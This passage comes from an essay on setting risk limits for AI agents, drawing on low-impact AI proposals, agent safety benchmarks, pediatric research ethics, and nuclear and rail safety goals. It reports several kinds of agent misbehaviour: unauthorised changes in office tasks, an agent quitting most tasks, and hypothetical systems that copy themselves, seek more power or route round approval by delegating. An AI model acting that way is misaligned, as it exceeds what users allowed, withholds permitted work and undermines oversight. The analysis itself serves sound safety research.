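where η is a small step size. The weight rises while impact exceeds the cap and falls when there is room to spare. People choose *L*, and the training process finds μ. Overman and Bayati's method for language-model agents, which adjusts the penalty weight until bad outcomes occur at a chosen rate, follows the same principle.

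Training a system to meet a limit directly, instead of tuning a fixed penalty, can save a lot of trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to work with at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs, while a method that aimed directly at the limit needed one. They acknowledge that such methods can be hard to get working and that a system that meets a limit in training may exceed it on new data. A developer would therefore also have to test the finished agent against the limit.

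### When any visible success counts as a large impact

Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry was that a powerful system may have no useful low-impact plan. If people notice what the system does, journalists may report it and others may respond, which could affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. A system that can predict those effects will score any visible success as a large impact. Its only options are then to do nothing or to have a large impact, whatever the value of μ.

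One way round this is to exempt the system's output from the calculation. Suppose the system sends a message, *O*. The designers also build a device that sends a random message if the system is off, so that *O* could appear in either case. Using the earlier notation, in which *X* means that the system is on and *V* is a combination of facts about the world, the impact becomes

*R* = the largest value, over all *V*, of |P(*V* given *X* and *O*) − P(*V* given ¬*X* and *O*)|

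This method compares the world in which the system sent the message with one in which the device sent the same words by chance. The message has the same effects in both worlds, so they cancel out. If the system also copied itself onto another computer, the copy would exist in only one world and would count as impact. But nothing limits the message itself, which could be a recipe for a drug with a hidden danger or a persuasive case for giving the system more power.

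The designers can instead compare only worlds in which the task succeeds. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, the system recommends one stock out of 1,000, and if the system is off, a random device recommends one. The designers later announce whether the recommended stock did better than all the others. The random device picks the best stock one time in 1,000. The system may make its own chance of success as high as it can, as long as the world after it succeeds resembles the world after the device succeeds by luck.

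This exempts whatever normally comes with success, including any harm. Suppose success meant making a tenfold profit, and most people who made one had committed fraud. Fraud would then be typical of the successful worlds used for comparison, so a system that committed it might score as having little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the chance of success without the system not to be too low. That rules out many of the tasks people most want help with, such as describing a new vaccine, which a random message would almost never do.

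"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes splitting a high-impact task between two systems. Suppose people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Saving the planet is a very large impact, so a low-impact system would not aim the laser. They therefore build two systems, one to calculate the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each is designed to limit only the impact it would have if the other were off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct number has little impact. Because both systems are in fact on, the laser receives both correct numbers and hits the asteroid.

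The trick fails if either system can find out that the other is running. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that robots able to look around would have to explain away what they saw, and that their behaviour would then be unpredictable. Having each system learn a general idea of low impact from cases where the other is off may not solve this, because the rule "do nothing if the other system is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" also fits all of those cases. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such rules.

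A limit based on everyday risk avoids much of this difficulty because it counts harm to people rather than change in general. News coverage of a successful treatment may change the course of medicine, but it doesn't injure the patient. The clinic's agent can make a very visible improvement to the booking system and stay within a limit on lost appointments.

### What a limit based on everyday risk would add

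Designers usually adjust μ until the agent completes its task, so the amount of disturbance they allow depends on the task. This is like an ethics board raising its risk limit until the study under review passes.

With a limit based on everyday risk, the developer would set the acceptable level of harm before tuning the agent. The clinic could decide that its agent must misdirect no more reminders than competent staff do, then try any penalty weight, instructions or safeguards that might achieve this. It would no longer accept more misdirected reminders in exchange for better performance on the task.

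The level would also come with a reason that patients could question. Someone can check the claim "Staff make this mistake twice in 10,000 appointments, and the agent must do no worse", but not "We set μ to 0.03". Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that relaxing any stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty weight weakens the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. In their example, a language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses ends up producing a few in exchange for being slightly more helpful, although nobody openly agreed to that.

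The limit would have to apply to rates of particular harms, since everyday risks can't be compared with abstract impact scores. If *R* measured such a rate, designers could set the cap by comparison with everyday risks.

A limit based on everyday risk might rule out every useful plan, because everyday risk depends on how people live and not on what a particular task requires. In the spam example with scores of 20 and 21, an everyday limit of 10 would exclude both plans. A limit of 30 would let the agent block all outside email. The agent would be restricted to the filter only if the limit happened to fall between 20 and 21.

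The everyday limit could still be right despite either failure. If the limit is 30 and blocking outside email still seems unacceptable, the measure probably leaves something out, such as the harm of losing a client's message. If the limit is 10 and the task is worth doing, the designers can look for a plan with smaller side effects or seek separate approval. They should not quietly raise the limit until the agent starts working.

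### How much usefulness safety costs

Experiments on language-model agents give some idea of how often developers will face this choice. Comparisons between models are encouraging. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) examined 2,688 test runs, 224 for each model. The models that behaved unsafely least often tended to make the most progress on their tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between unsafe behaviour and full or partial completion. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other.)

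*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It counted any change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Choosing the right model could therefore greatly reduce side effects without reducing the number of tasks completed.

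These comparisons don't show what happens when a developer restricts a given model. A more capable model may be safer and more useful than a weaker one, but still become less useful when told to be careful.

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of telling an agent to quit when it can't rule out harm. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools and the user's instructions leave out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An ordinary agent sent the money to the first address, while an agent with the instruction to quit stopped and asked.

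Across 12 models, those instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and its helpfulness fell by 0.015 even though it quit 72% of its tasks.

That loss looks too small for an agent that abandons almost three-quarters of its tasks. Benjamin Plaut, who supervised the study, later found that under ToolEmu's scoring instructions, helpfulness essentially meant completing the task *safely*. An agent that succeeded by taking a risk already got a low score, so quitting instead would barely lower it. With references to safety removed from the instructions, GPT-4o mini averaged 2.44 for helpfulness, compared with 0.94 in the earlier study, although other parts of the setup had changed too.

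In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used the revised score to study training. Plaut collected 3,888 runs from 27 models and formed pairs in which one run scored much higher than the other. Plaut then trained four fairly small open models to favour the better run in each pair, using half of the ToolEmu tasks for training and the other half for testing.

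Plaut found that safety training made the models much safer than training for helpfulness alone, and on average 84% of that gain remained after later training for helpfulness. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained. Across all the forms of training, safer models tended to be less helpful, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on the average of the two scores gave a result on the same line.

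Improving both helpfulness and safety may still be possible, even though these models failed to do it. GPT-5.1, which Plaut tested without further training, scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. Plaut also lists the scores that different kinds of behaviour typically get. The last column gives their average.

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse completely | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
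| Complete the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
| Notice what is missing and offer the user clear options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Find out what is safe, then complete the task | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The problem may have been the choice of training pairs. It was not the balance between the two goals, because the average ranks the best behaviour highest. For the combined training, Plaut kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. Since no average can exceed 3, the worse run in each pair averaged 1 or less. Complete refusals and unsafe successes typically average at least 1.5, so hardly any pairs would have shown a model that a safe success was better than either. Plaut notes that the combined training had far fewer pairs than the others, and leaves open whether the trade-off comes from the data, the training method or the goals themselves.

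Developers can also restrict an agent with simple rules. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two on 115 of its harder tasks. A *preview* rule required the agent to list every change before making any. A *confirmation* rule required it to stop and ask before changing anything the user hadn't named or anything visible outside the workplace. Of these tasks, 45 were ambiguous, and the benchmark automatically counted their goals as achieved. The last column below excludes those 45 tasks.

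| Model | Rule | Runs with an unauthorised change | Clear tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 18% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | Preview | 13% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | Confirmation | 5% | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | 25% | 90% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Preview | 20% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Confirmation | 12% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | None | 24% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Preview | 13% | 93% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Confirmation | 7% | 74% |

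The confirmation rule cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered the published completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points, and completion of the clear tasks alone by 21 to 27 points. The preview rule lowered completion less, but it produced a statistically significant reduction in unauthorised changes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

Much of the drop in task completion when agents ask for confirmation may come from the test itself. When an agent asked a question, nobody answered, so the task stayed unfinished. In a real office, the user could say yes and the agent could carry on. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) tested agents on simulated errands with a user they could ask. An agent called Fo completed 71% of its errands, compared with 50% to 64% for base models. In runs designed to tempt the agents to act without the user's agreement, Fo avoided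 doing so 94% of the time, compared with 59% to 75% for base models. Adding safeguards to Fo did not visibly reduce the number of errands it completed. The remaining drawback is that answering questions takes the user's time, which the completion rates don't include.

A developer with a fixed limit could use figures like these to choose a setting. Suppose the limit allowed unauthorised changes in 15% of runs on the 115 office tasks. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus would meet it with the preview rule and still complete most of the clear tasks. At a limit of 10%, both would need the confirmation rule, and Kimi K2.5 would fail with either rule. Its developer would have to restrict its tools or use another model. (Both limits are invented, and a real one would need rates from ordinary work, because the benchmark's tasks were built to provoke mistakes.)

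## How to approve valuable work that exceeds the limit

An everyday-risk limit will sometimes exclude every useful plan for a task that is still worth doing. This problem is common in research ethics. If no study could exceed minimal risk, nobody could test chemotherapy on children with cancer. American regulators therefore created routes for approving riskier studies. Each route adds a condition to offset the extra risk, such as a likely benefit to the child or a more thorough review.

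### Four routes for research with children

Sections 46.404 to 46.407 of the federal rules sort studies of children by their risk and by what the child may gain.

| Section | Type of study | Who can approve it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.404 | No more than minimal risk | Ethics board | The general rules for research |
| 46.405 | More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | Ethics board | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives |
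| 46.406 | A minor increase over minimal risk, with no direct benefit | Ethics board | The experience is of a kind the children know, and the study is likely to yield vital knowledge about their disorder or condition |
| 46.407 | Any other study that could help with a serious problem affecting children | Federal government, after a national panel and public comment | The study follows sound ethical principles |

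All four routes also require the parents' permission and the assent of children who are able to give it.

The direct-benefit route allows chemotherapy trials but, as under Component Analysis, the benefit must come from the procedure that carries the risk. The National Academies explain that if a trial also includes taking bone marrow purely for research, that procedure must carry no more than a minor increase over minimal risk. Researchers might have to use lighter sedation to keep the risk that low.

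### What counts as a direct benefit

The regulations don't define "direct benefit". The National Academies take it to mean a tangible improvement for the child, such as a cure or relief from pain. They exclude payment and side benefits such as learning about one's illness or meeting other patients.

Excluding payment matters because researchers could otherwise justify almost any risk by paying more. Yet when Shah and colleagues surveyed board chairs, some counted payment as a benefit, and about half counted free examinations or medicines that the research didn't need. On that view, a dangerous procedure that does nothing for the child could qualify for the direct-benefit route if the researchers added a free check-up.

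Whether a study offers a benefit can also depend on events outside it. Reviewers disagreed about a proposed test of diluted smallpox vaccine in young children. Smallpox no longer occurs naturally, so the vaccine would protect a child only if someone deliberately released the virus. One reviewer thought this benefit highly speculative. Another pointed out that most research on vaccines for common childhood illnesses could benefit the participants, and that the risks were low. Reviewers could agree on the medical facts and still choose different approval routes because they disagreed about how likely a terrorist attack was.

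### How much is a minor increase?

The minor-increase route was controversial from the start, and two of the National Commission's 11 members dissented from it. The majority argued that a foreseeable benefit to an identifiable group of children could justify a little more risk to the children in the study.

Neither the Commission nor the regulations defined "minor increase". Later advisers described it as "just a bit more" than minimal risk, which is little clearer. Boards can compare minimal risk with the risks of daily life, but they have no such comparison for a minor increase. If the everyday limit is *d*₀, one board might allow up to 1.1*d*₀ and another up to 2*d*₀ without either breaking the rule.

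The difference can determine whether a board may approve a study. Shah and colleagues asked board chairs about electromyography, which records electrical activity in muscles. When the test offered no direct benefit, 53% of chairs said it posed at most a minor increase in risk, so their boards could approve it. Another 41% thought the risk was higher, which would rule out local approval.

The other conditions are also open to interpretation. The procedure must be reasonably similar to what the children already experience or expect, partly so that they know what they are agreeing to. But a child who has had several painful needles may fear the next one more, and the Commission warned researchers not to assume that familiarity helps.

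The word "condition" is harder to define. An earlier federal advisory committee gave adolescence and poverty as examples, but if being a teenager is a condition, researchers can expose almost any teenager to the extra risk. The National Academies would require scientific evidence that the characteristic harms children's health or makes future illness more likely. That standard would still include children who are healthy now but likely to become ill.

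Levine and colleagues describe a dispute about such children. Researchers wanted to test whether oral insulin could prevent type 1 diabetes in patients' relatives whose blood showed warning signs. Fourteen boards approved the study, but another objected that the children weren't ill and so had no "condition". It also worried about the sugar in a screening test. The local researcher replied that a 35-kilogram child would drink 61 grams of glucose, less than the 64 grams in a medium orange drink at McDonald's. The board dropped its plan to refer the study to the national panel and approved it six months after the researcher first submitted it. The comparison with an everyday drink helped address the risk, but it couldn't settle what counted as a condition.

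### The national panel

A board that can't approve a study may refer it to the federal government. The process appears in HHS's *Draft Guidance on Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable*, which the department issued with the FDA in 2023:

1. The board explains why the study doesn't qualify for the other three routes, and finds that it could help with a serious problem affecting children.
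2. Officials check that they have enough information and decide which agency is responsible.
3. The agency announces a public meeting, publishes the study documents and invites comments.
4. Experts discuss the study and make recommendations.
5. The Secretary of HHS, the head of the FDA or both make the decision.

Companies may ask officials to remove trade secrets from the documents. But if they want so much removed that the public can't review the study properly, the FDA may be unable to proceed, in which case the study can't go ahead.

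Wendler (2013), in *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk Pediatric Research?*, describes a case that a panel considered in 2008. Doctors wanted to give the drug G-CSF to healthy children who were donating bone marrow to a sick sibling. The drug increases the number of stem cells doctors can collect. The panel found that its risk to the donors was more than a minor increase over minimal risk. One member argued that such a risk was too high to be consistent with sound ethical principles, while others replied that the rules didn't forbid it. The panel recommended approval because the donors might benefit psychologically from helping their siblings.

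That reason is weaker than it sounds. The trial compared marrow collected after G-CSF with ordinary marrow, so children in both groups would be helping a sibling. Only the extra help the drug might provide could justify its extra risk to the donor. A child may also find it very hard to refuse when a sibling's life is at stake. Wendler accepts psychological benefit as a possible justification but warns that it is hard to verify and easy to abuse.

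The panel's disagreement exposed a gap in the rules, which set no explicit upper limit on risk for this route. Some official advisers thought a minor increase was the limit anyway, while others thought there was none. Wendler proposes making a minor increase the limit, with two exceptions. The first is for young people who understand the study and agree to take part, with their parents' permission. The second is for studies whose indirect benefits to the participants are large enough to justify the risk. Since the G-CSF panel relied on an indirect benefit, the second exception could leave much of the gap in place.

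Wendler knew of no documented case in which the missing limit had led to harm to a child, and the government rarely uses this route. Still, the National Academies noted that the route's wording is arguably weaker than that of the minor-increase route. A riskier study only has to "further" understanding of a serious problem, whereas a study with a minor increase in risk must produce knowledge of vital importance. The committee sensibly recommended that national panels require vital importance too.

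### Why adults need fewer routes

The rules have no minor-increase category for adults because the regulators assumed that adults can decide for themselves whether to accept more risk. Even when a volunteer is willing, the board must find the risks reasonable.

The board must also check that researchers have removed unnecessary risks. It should ask whether a safer method would answer the scientific question equally well. If so, researchers must use it, even if the benefits would have justified the original risk. If every safer method would spoil the study, the board decides whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Cooper and McNair (2016) point out in *The Practical Ethicist Advises* that the board can't require researchers to reduce risk as far as possible, since the surest way to do that is to forbid the study.

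Section 46.116 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the requirements for consent. Researchers must begin with the key information and help people understand why they might or might not want to take part, rather than just list isolated facts. They must describe the foreseeable risks, expected benefits and suitable alternatives, give people enough opportunity to decide, and minimize pressure. Participants can withdraw without penalty. A consent form can't make them give up their legal rights or excuse the researchers from liability for negligence.

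### Three routes for an AI agent

An AI agent could similarly carry out routine actions without asking, get the user's informed approval for riskier ones, and wait for outside reviewers' approval before imposing larger risks on other people. The table applies this to the clinic whose agent moves appointments.

| Route | Example | What replaces consent | What replaces direct benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
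| The agent goes ahead | It sends reminders, with an error rate within the limit | Low risk, ordinary precautions and a way to correct mistakes | A type of work that is worth doing |
| The user approves first | It spends the clinic's money on new booking software | Informed approval from whoever would bear the loss | A gain to the user that justifies the risk and that no safer option matches |
| Outside reviewers approve first | It decides which patients can safely wait longer for a scan | Independent review, with patients taking part, plus notice and a right to object | A gain to the patients at risk, or a vital one to a group they belong to |

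How an action gets approved depends on its risk as well as on whether someone can undo it. A reminder can't be taken back once it is sent, but asking for approval of every one would be pointless if the agent already made fewer serious mistakes than competent staff.

An approval request should resemble a consent form more than most software prompts do. For a delete command, it should state that the command erases last year's bookings, that there is no backup, and that moving them to an archive would free nearly as much space. A prompt that only says "Run this delete command?" gives the user almost nothing on which to base a decision. The user should see the request before the agent starts, because stopping a job halfway can be dangerous. As with a consent form, the user's approval shouldn't excuse the developer from liability for negligence.

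Outside reviewers would have to approve types of work in advance, because an agent can't stop for six months whenever it meets a difficult case. They could approve the scan system for certain patients, with a maximum delay and a doctor to handle exceptions, and the agent could work within those conditions. A hospital's own patient-safety committee might review work that slightly exceeds the everyday limit, as local boards do for a minor increase. Larger risks would need a public panel, and a company unwilling to disclose enough to the public for a proper review wouldn't get approval.

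"Slight" would need a more careful definition than the research rules gave it. If competent staff reveal two appointments in 10,000 to the wrong person, the committee could limit its own approvals to three in 10,000 and send anything higher to the panel. That limit would be partly arbitrary, but everyone would know when the committee had exceeded its authority.

### Why a user can't approve risks to bystanders

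A user can consent to the risk of an agent's mistake if it would harm only them, much as an adult volunteer can consent to take part in a study. If the mistake would hurt somebody else, the user is more like a researcher who wants the study to go ahead, and even a researcher who has read the consent forms carefully can't sign them for the participants.

Parents' power to give permission for their children to take part in research is a poor precedent for letting users accept risks for strangers. Society expects parents to know their children and care about their interests, and the law still limits the research risks parents can accept on their behalf. An agent's user may know nothing about the stranger whose records the agent is about to send, and may gain from sending them.

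The simplest solution is to ask the person at risk. For example, a patient can give an agent permission to discuss their illness with their employer. Asking becomes impractical when an agent affects thousands of people or doesn't know who they are. Under the general research rule, boards can waive consent only if the risk is minimal. The closest equivalent for AI would let an agent act without asking bystanders only while it stayed within the everyday limit.

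Research rules let boards waive consent for studies of public benefit or service programmes if state or local officials run or approve the research and it couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The research doesn't have to be minimal risk, but the board must still find the risks reasonable. A city could cite this waiver as a precedent for letting an agent process welfare claims without asking every claimant, since elected officials answer to the public for the programme. But people who depend on welfare often have little political influence, so if the agent's risks to them exceeded the everyday limit, the city should still need independent reviewers, including some claimants.

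Direct benefit also has to be judged separately for each bystander. A patient who gets an earlier appointment because of the agent benefits directly, but that appointment does nothing for another patient whose data leaked. Where bystanders don't benefit personally, the conditions for a minor increase suggest a fair test. The extra risk would have to be slight and of a familiar kind, and the work would have to be vital to a group that includes the people who bear the risk. An agent that reorganised cancer referrals might pass this test for patients awaiting a diagnosis. An agent that searched the same patients' records for sales leads wouldn't, even if the company offered to pay them, because payment doesn't count as a direct benefit.

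### What developers publish now

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) told models to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. It also listed controlling side effects as a way to reduce the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

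OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it says it did this because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. The models should also consider the circumstances of the people they affect.

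Users can explicitly override the Spec's "user-level" rules but not its "root-level" ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but mentions an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, because of what users could already do.

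The change makes sense when users bear the risk themselves. It also fits OpenAI's general position, as Mowshowitz describes it, that a model should warn people about a bad decision but let them make it. The change makes less sense for risks to bystanders, whose protection shouldn't depend on a user-level rule. Bystanders still have some protection at root level, where the new version puts more emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law.

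Two other additions to the Spec would help with any approval system. A root-level rule requires a model to treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly thought it was in a simulation might delete real records without asking. The Spec also bars models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action, which should stop an agent from avoiding an approval request by passing the job to another agent.

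Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work. None of the three is independent of the work in the way a national panel is independent of researchers. OpenAI can protect bystanders by prohibiting an action, but a prohibition provides no way to approve valuable work that exposes bystanders to more than everyday risk. The Spec also describes intentions more than results. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

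Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The version published in January 2026 says that Claude should be especially careful about destructive actions, and that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before one. It also treats being unhelpful as a real drawback. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as making its choices easy to reverse and carrying on with other work. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how severe, widespread and reversible it is, and whether anyone consented to it. The constitution's example of consent is a user who wants information that could endanger only that user, and a user's approval works best in this case.

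Both companies leave more to the model's judgement than a measured limit would. That gives the model room to handle unfamiliar situations, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model should have asked. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have little independent guidance for writing model specs.

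### Do people read approval requests?

A user's approval is informed only if the user has considered the request. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. They seem to have approved out of habit, though the figure alone doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which would do harm, and its user approves 930. The 93% approval rate doesn't show how many of the harmful requests the user caught. A careful user could have rejected all ten, while a user who rejected requests at random would probably have approved at least nine of them.

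Anthropic also found that people changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is reasonable for code changes they can reverse. Watching is less useful when the agent is about to send an email, since the user may not notice a mistake until after the email is sent.

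Older evidence from web browsers shows that people don't click through every warning, and suggests that they respond differently to different warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, while Firefox users ignored about a third. Users of both browsers ignored between a tenth and a quarter of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. The two browsers had different users and different designs, so the study doesn't show exactly why their results differed.

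A developer could measure users' attention directly by mixing in some requests they should reject, on a copy of the system where approving them does no harm. If users catch a share *c* of the harmful requests, a risk of *s* falls to (1 − *c*)*s*. The clinic agent causes three leaks per 10,000 appointments and the staff cause two, so checking the reminders would have to catch at least a third of the agent's leaks to bring it down to the staff's rate.

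Asking about every reminder would probably make that harder. At ten seconds each, 10,000 requests would take almost 28 hours, and few people would still be reading closely by the end. The clinic could instead have the agent flag only the reminders whose contact details had recently changed or didn't match, and group them so a staff member could check them in one sitting.

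## How to limit the total of many small risks

A study may expose a few hundred people to a risk once each, while an AI agent may act billions of times. A limit that seems strict for one action can therefore allow a lot of harm in total.

### Adding up a billion actions

In a 2005 study of everyday risks, Wendler and colleagues estimated a younger child's risk of dying on an average car trip at about 0.06 per million. A study that exposed 500 children to that risk once each would cause 0.00003 expected deaths, so researchers could run about 33,000 such studies before expecting one death. An AI agent that took a billion actions, each with the same risk, would cause 60 expected deaths.

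Ignoring very small risks would not limit their total. When Rid and colleagues compared medical procedures with everyday activities, they plotted no likelihood below one in 100 million because they assumed that smaller ones rarely affect anyone's judgement. That convention is sensible for one procedure on one patient, but a billion actions that each carried a one in 100 million risk of death would still be expected to cause ten deaths.

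The total also doesn't show who bears the risk. If each of the billion actions affected a different person, each person would face the risk of one car trip. But if an agent affected the same person 100 times a day, that person would face the risk of 36,500 car trips a year, or about a 1 in 460 chance of death. A limit on each action therefore doesn't control the total risk or any one person's share of it.

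Regulators of nuclear power and railways have faced a similar problem, because both technologies run all year near large numbers of people. They have capped the yearly risk allowed from a system at a small fraction of the risk people already face.

### The nuclear safety goals

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to define how safe a reactor should be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the two numerical goals the agency adopted in 1986. The first limits prompt deaths from reactor accidents among people living within a mile of a plant, and the second limits cancer deaths from the plant's operation among people living within ten miles. In each case, the plant may add no more than 0.1% to the risk from other causes.

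| Type of death | Risk from other causes, per person per year | Limit for the plant (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 500 per million | 0.5 per million |
| Cancer | 2,000 per million | 2 per million |

(The limits come from industry guidance, and the background risks follow from dividing them by 0.1%.)

The reference group for accidents is the general American population, including people with dangerous jobs and habits. Research ethics would usually compare the risk with the risks of a safer life, but the nuclear goals allow only a thousandth of the background risk. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute had proposed an upper limit equal to the accepted risks of routine living, about 100 deaths per million people a year. His limit is much closer to the minimal-risk standard and is 200 times the limit the agency chose for accidents.

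The agency explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern, but that a larger risk wouldn't necessarily be significant. The percentage was therefore a judgement about what neighbours should have to accept, and many people in the industry thought 1% would be more appropriate.

As the agency's advisory committee pointed out in 1985, the goals don't limit the total number of deaths, because the cancer goal stays the same however many people live near the plant. At two deaths per million people a year, a plant with 10,000 people nearby could cause one expected cancer death every 50 years, while a plant with a million nearby could cause two every year.

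Earlier proposals did limit the total. In 1980 the advisory committee suggested a goal of fewer than two cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for the same output. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, suggested a limit of 0.1 deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity.

Nuclear regulators have preferred reactor sites with few people nearby. New rules from March 2026 keep that preference but let companies propose sites in more populated areas if the benefits to society outweigh the additional risks, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

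The goals also cover only deaths. An accident that made a town uninhabitable but killed nobody would not breach them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRC staff offered the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage, but the agency chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead. The agency also left sabotage out of the 1983 version of the goals because nobody had a basis for measuring that risk. Both omissions would matter for AI, since an agent can do serious harm without killing anyone, and people may deliberately misuse it.

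Nobody can confirm a risk of 0.5 per million by watching a few reactors, so the NRC also uses goals that are easier to assess. Severe core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. If the containment building fails early in no more than one in ten of those cases, a large early release of radiation should happen less than once in 100,000 years. A developer could similarly set one limit on how often an agent makes a dangerous error and another on how often its safeguards miss such an error.

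People still disagree about how binding the goals should be. *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (Stein, 2022) opposed using them to assess a plant's performance. An NRC official deleted a paragraph of the draft 2026 rules for "inappropriately codifying" the numbers. The final rules accept the goals as one way to assess a plant's overall risk, but let companies propose others. One commenter complained that the basis for the numbers was unclear, and the NRC replied that their history was well documented. In August 2026, the NRC invited comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), its draft guidance on acceptable alternatives.

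### The rail rule

European rail engineers have a rule called *minimum endogenous mortality*. A new transport system must not noticeably increase the risk of death from technological causes, such as traffic, machinery and sport, for children aged 5 to 15 in developed countries, the age group least likely to die. Engineers take this risk to be 200 per million a year.

To turn this into a limit, engineers assume that a person is exposed to as many as 20 technical systems and give each an equal share:

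200 per million ÷ 20 = 10 per million

A rail system may therefore expose a person to a risk of death of at most 10 in a million per year. The rule allows ten times that risk for serious injuries and 100 times for minor ones. The limit is stricter for systems that could kill very large numbers of people at once.

The rule is guidance, and engineers can choose another method. *prEN 50126-2*, a draft European standard, puts it in an annex alongside alternatives such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. *Railway applications*, a European report on setting safety requirements, covers both approaches.

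A very safe reference group doesn't guarantee a strict limit. The rail limit's reference group is close to the healthy child in the original definition of minimal risk. Yet the rail limit is 20 times the nuclear limit for accidental deaths, because the rail limit allows 5% of the background risk and the nuclear limit allows 0.1%.

The background figure is also out of date. In western Europe, the death rate for children of this age is now around 100 per million a year, even with disease included. Using the current figure would cut the limit by at least half. Engineers could then keep the new figure fixed, so that later increases in everyday risk, including any caused by AI, would not loosen the limit.

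The number 20 is an assumption too. If a person were exposed to 100 systems and each used its full allowance, the total would be 1,000 per million, five times the background figure. Equal shares also give a trivial system the same allowance as a vital one.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as one system. A railway's brakes and signals can't each have the full 10 per million, and the draft standard includes methods for dividing a requirement among a system's parts. AI developers would need a similar rule for an agent that delegates tasks to other agents.

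### Can anyone ignore a very small risk?

Anyone setting a limit on total risk has to decide which risks to include. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off based on everyday life. A healthy man of 56 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying within a day and didn't worry about it, so Buffon thought people could treat any chance that small as zero. But a billion actions that each had that chance of killing someone would cause 100,000 deaths on average.

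The legal scholar Matthew Adler argues in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that fully rational policymakers would not use cut-offs below which risks are ignored. A tiny probability should count for very little, but there is no point at which it should suddenly count for nothing. Adler accepts that some cut-offs may be useful shortcuts for people with limited time and information, but it is unclear which ones or how to identify them.

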